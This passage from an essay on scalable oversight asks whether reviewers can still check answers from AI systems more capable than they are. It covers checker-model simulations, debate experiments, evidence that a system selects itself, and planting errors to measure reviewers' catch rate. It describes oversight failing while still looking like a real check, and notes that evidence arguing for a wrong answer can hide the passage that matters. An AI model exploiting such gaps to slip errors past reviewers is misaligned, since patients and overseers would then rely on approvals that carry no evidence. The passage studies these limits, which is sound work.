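A more capable checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the harder test. When checking GPT-5.5, it accepted 73% of the right initial answers and 37% of the wrong ones. These simulations can't show where human reviewers would reach the same limit, but they show that a review can stop working while the reviewer keeps asking questions and making decisions.

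### A real check or the appearance of one

Evidence can probably prolong meaningful checking. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people did little better than chance on their own, yet those who read arguments for both answers caught more of the AI's mistakes. Debate moved people away from false beliefs when a single advocate did not. Good evidence can also let reviewers answer smaller questions in place of one they can't answer. These smaller questions, such as whether a quotation matches its source or whether two conference sessions overlap, don't get harder as the system becomes more capable.

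The opposing argument is that someone still has to decide whether the answers to the small questions settle the large one. A doctor might confirm that every quotation is genuine but be unable to tell whether together they support a diagnosis of melanoma. The system usually chooses the evidence too, and a source arguing for the wrong answer can obscure the passage that matters. The practised fact-checkers gained nothing from quotations, so a lack of evidence isn't always the reviewer's problem. If the gap in ability is large enough, a person may read everything on the screen, think hard about it and still be no more likely to catch an error than by guessing. Their approval would then give a patient no evidence about whether the diagnosis was right.

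These conclusions are compatible, because the capability gap at which checking fails depends on the task. People can check matrix products and conference schedules from a system of any capability if they have time to run the checks. Checking diagnoses made from photographs may fail at a much smaller gap, unless the doctor can order a biopsy. Withholding the verdict can help while reviewers can still reach the right answer from the evidence, but once they can't, it only deprives them of the system's right answers.

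An organisation could test how well its reviewers check a system by planting errors in the system's output and comparing the reviewers' catch rate with the rate they would get by guessing. But whoever plants the errors has to know the right answers, so this test can't measure how well people check a system on questions that only the system can answer.
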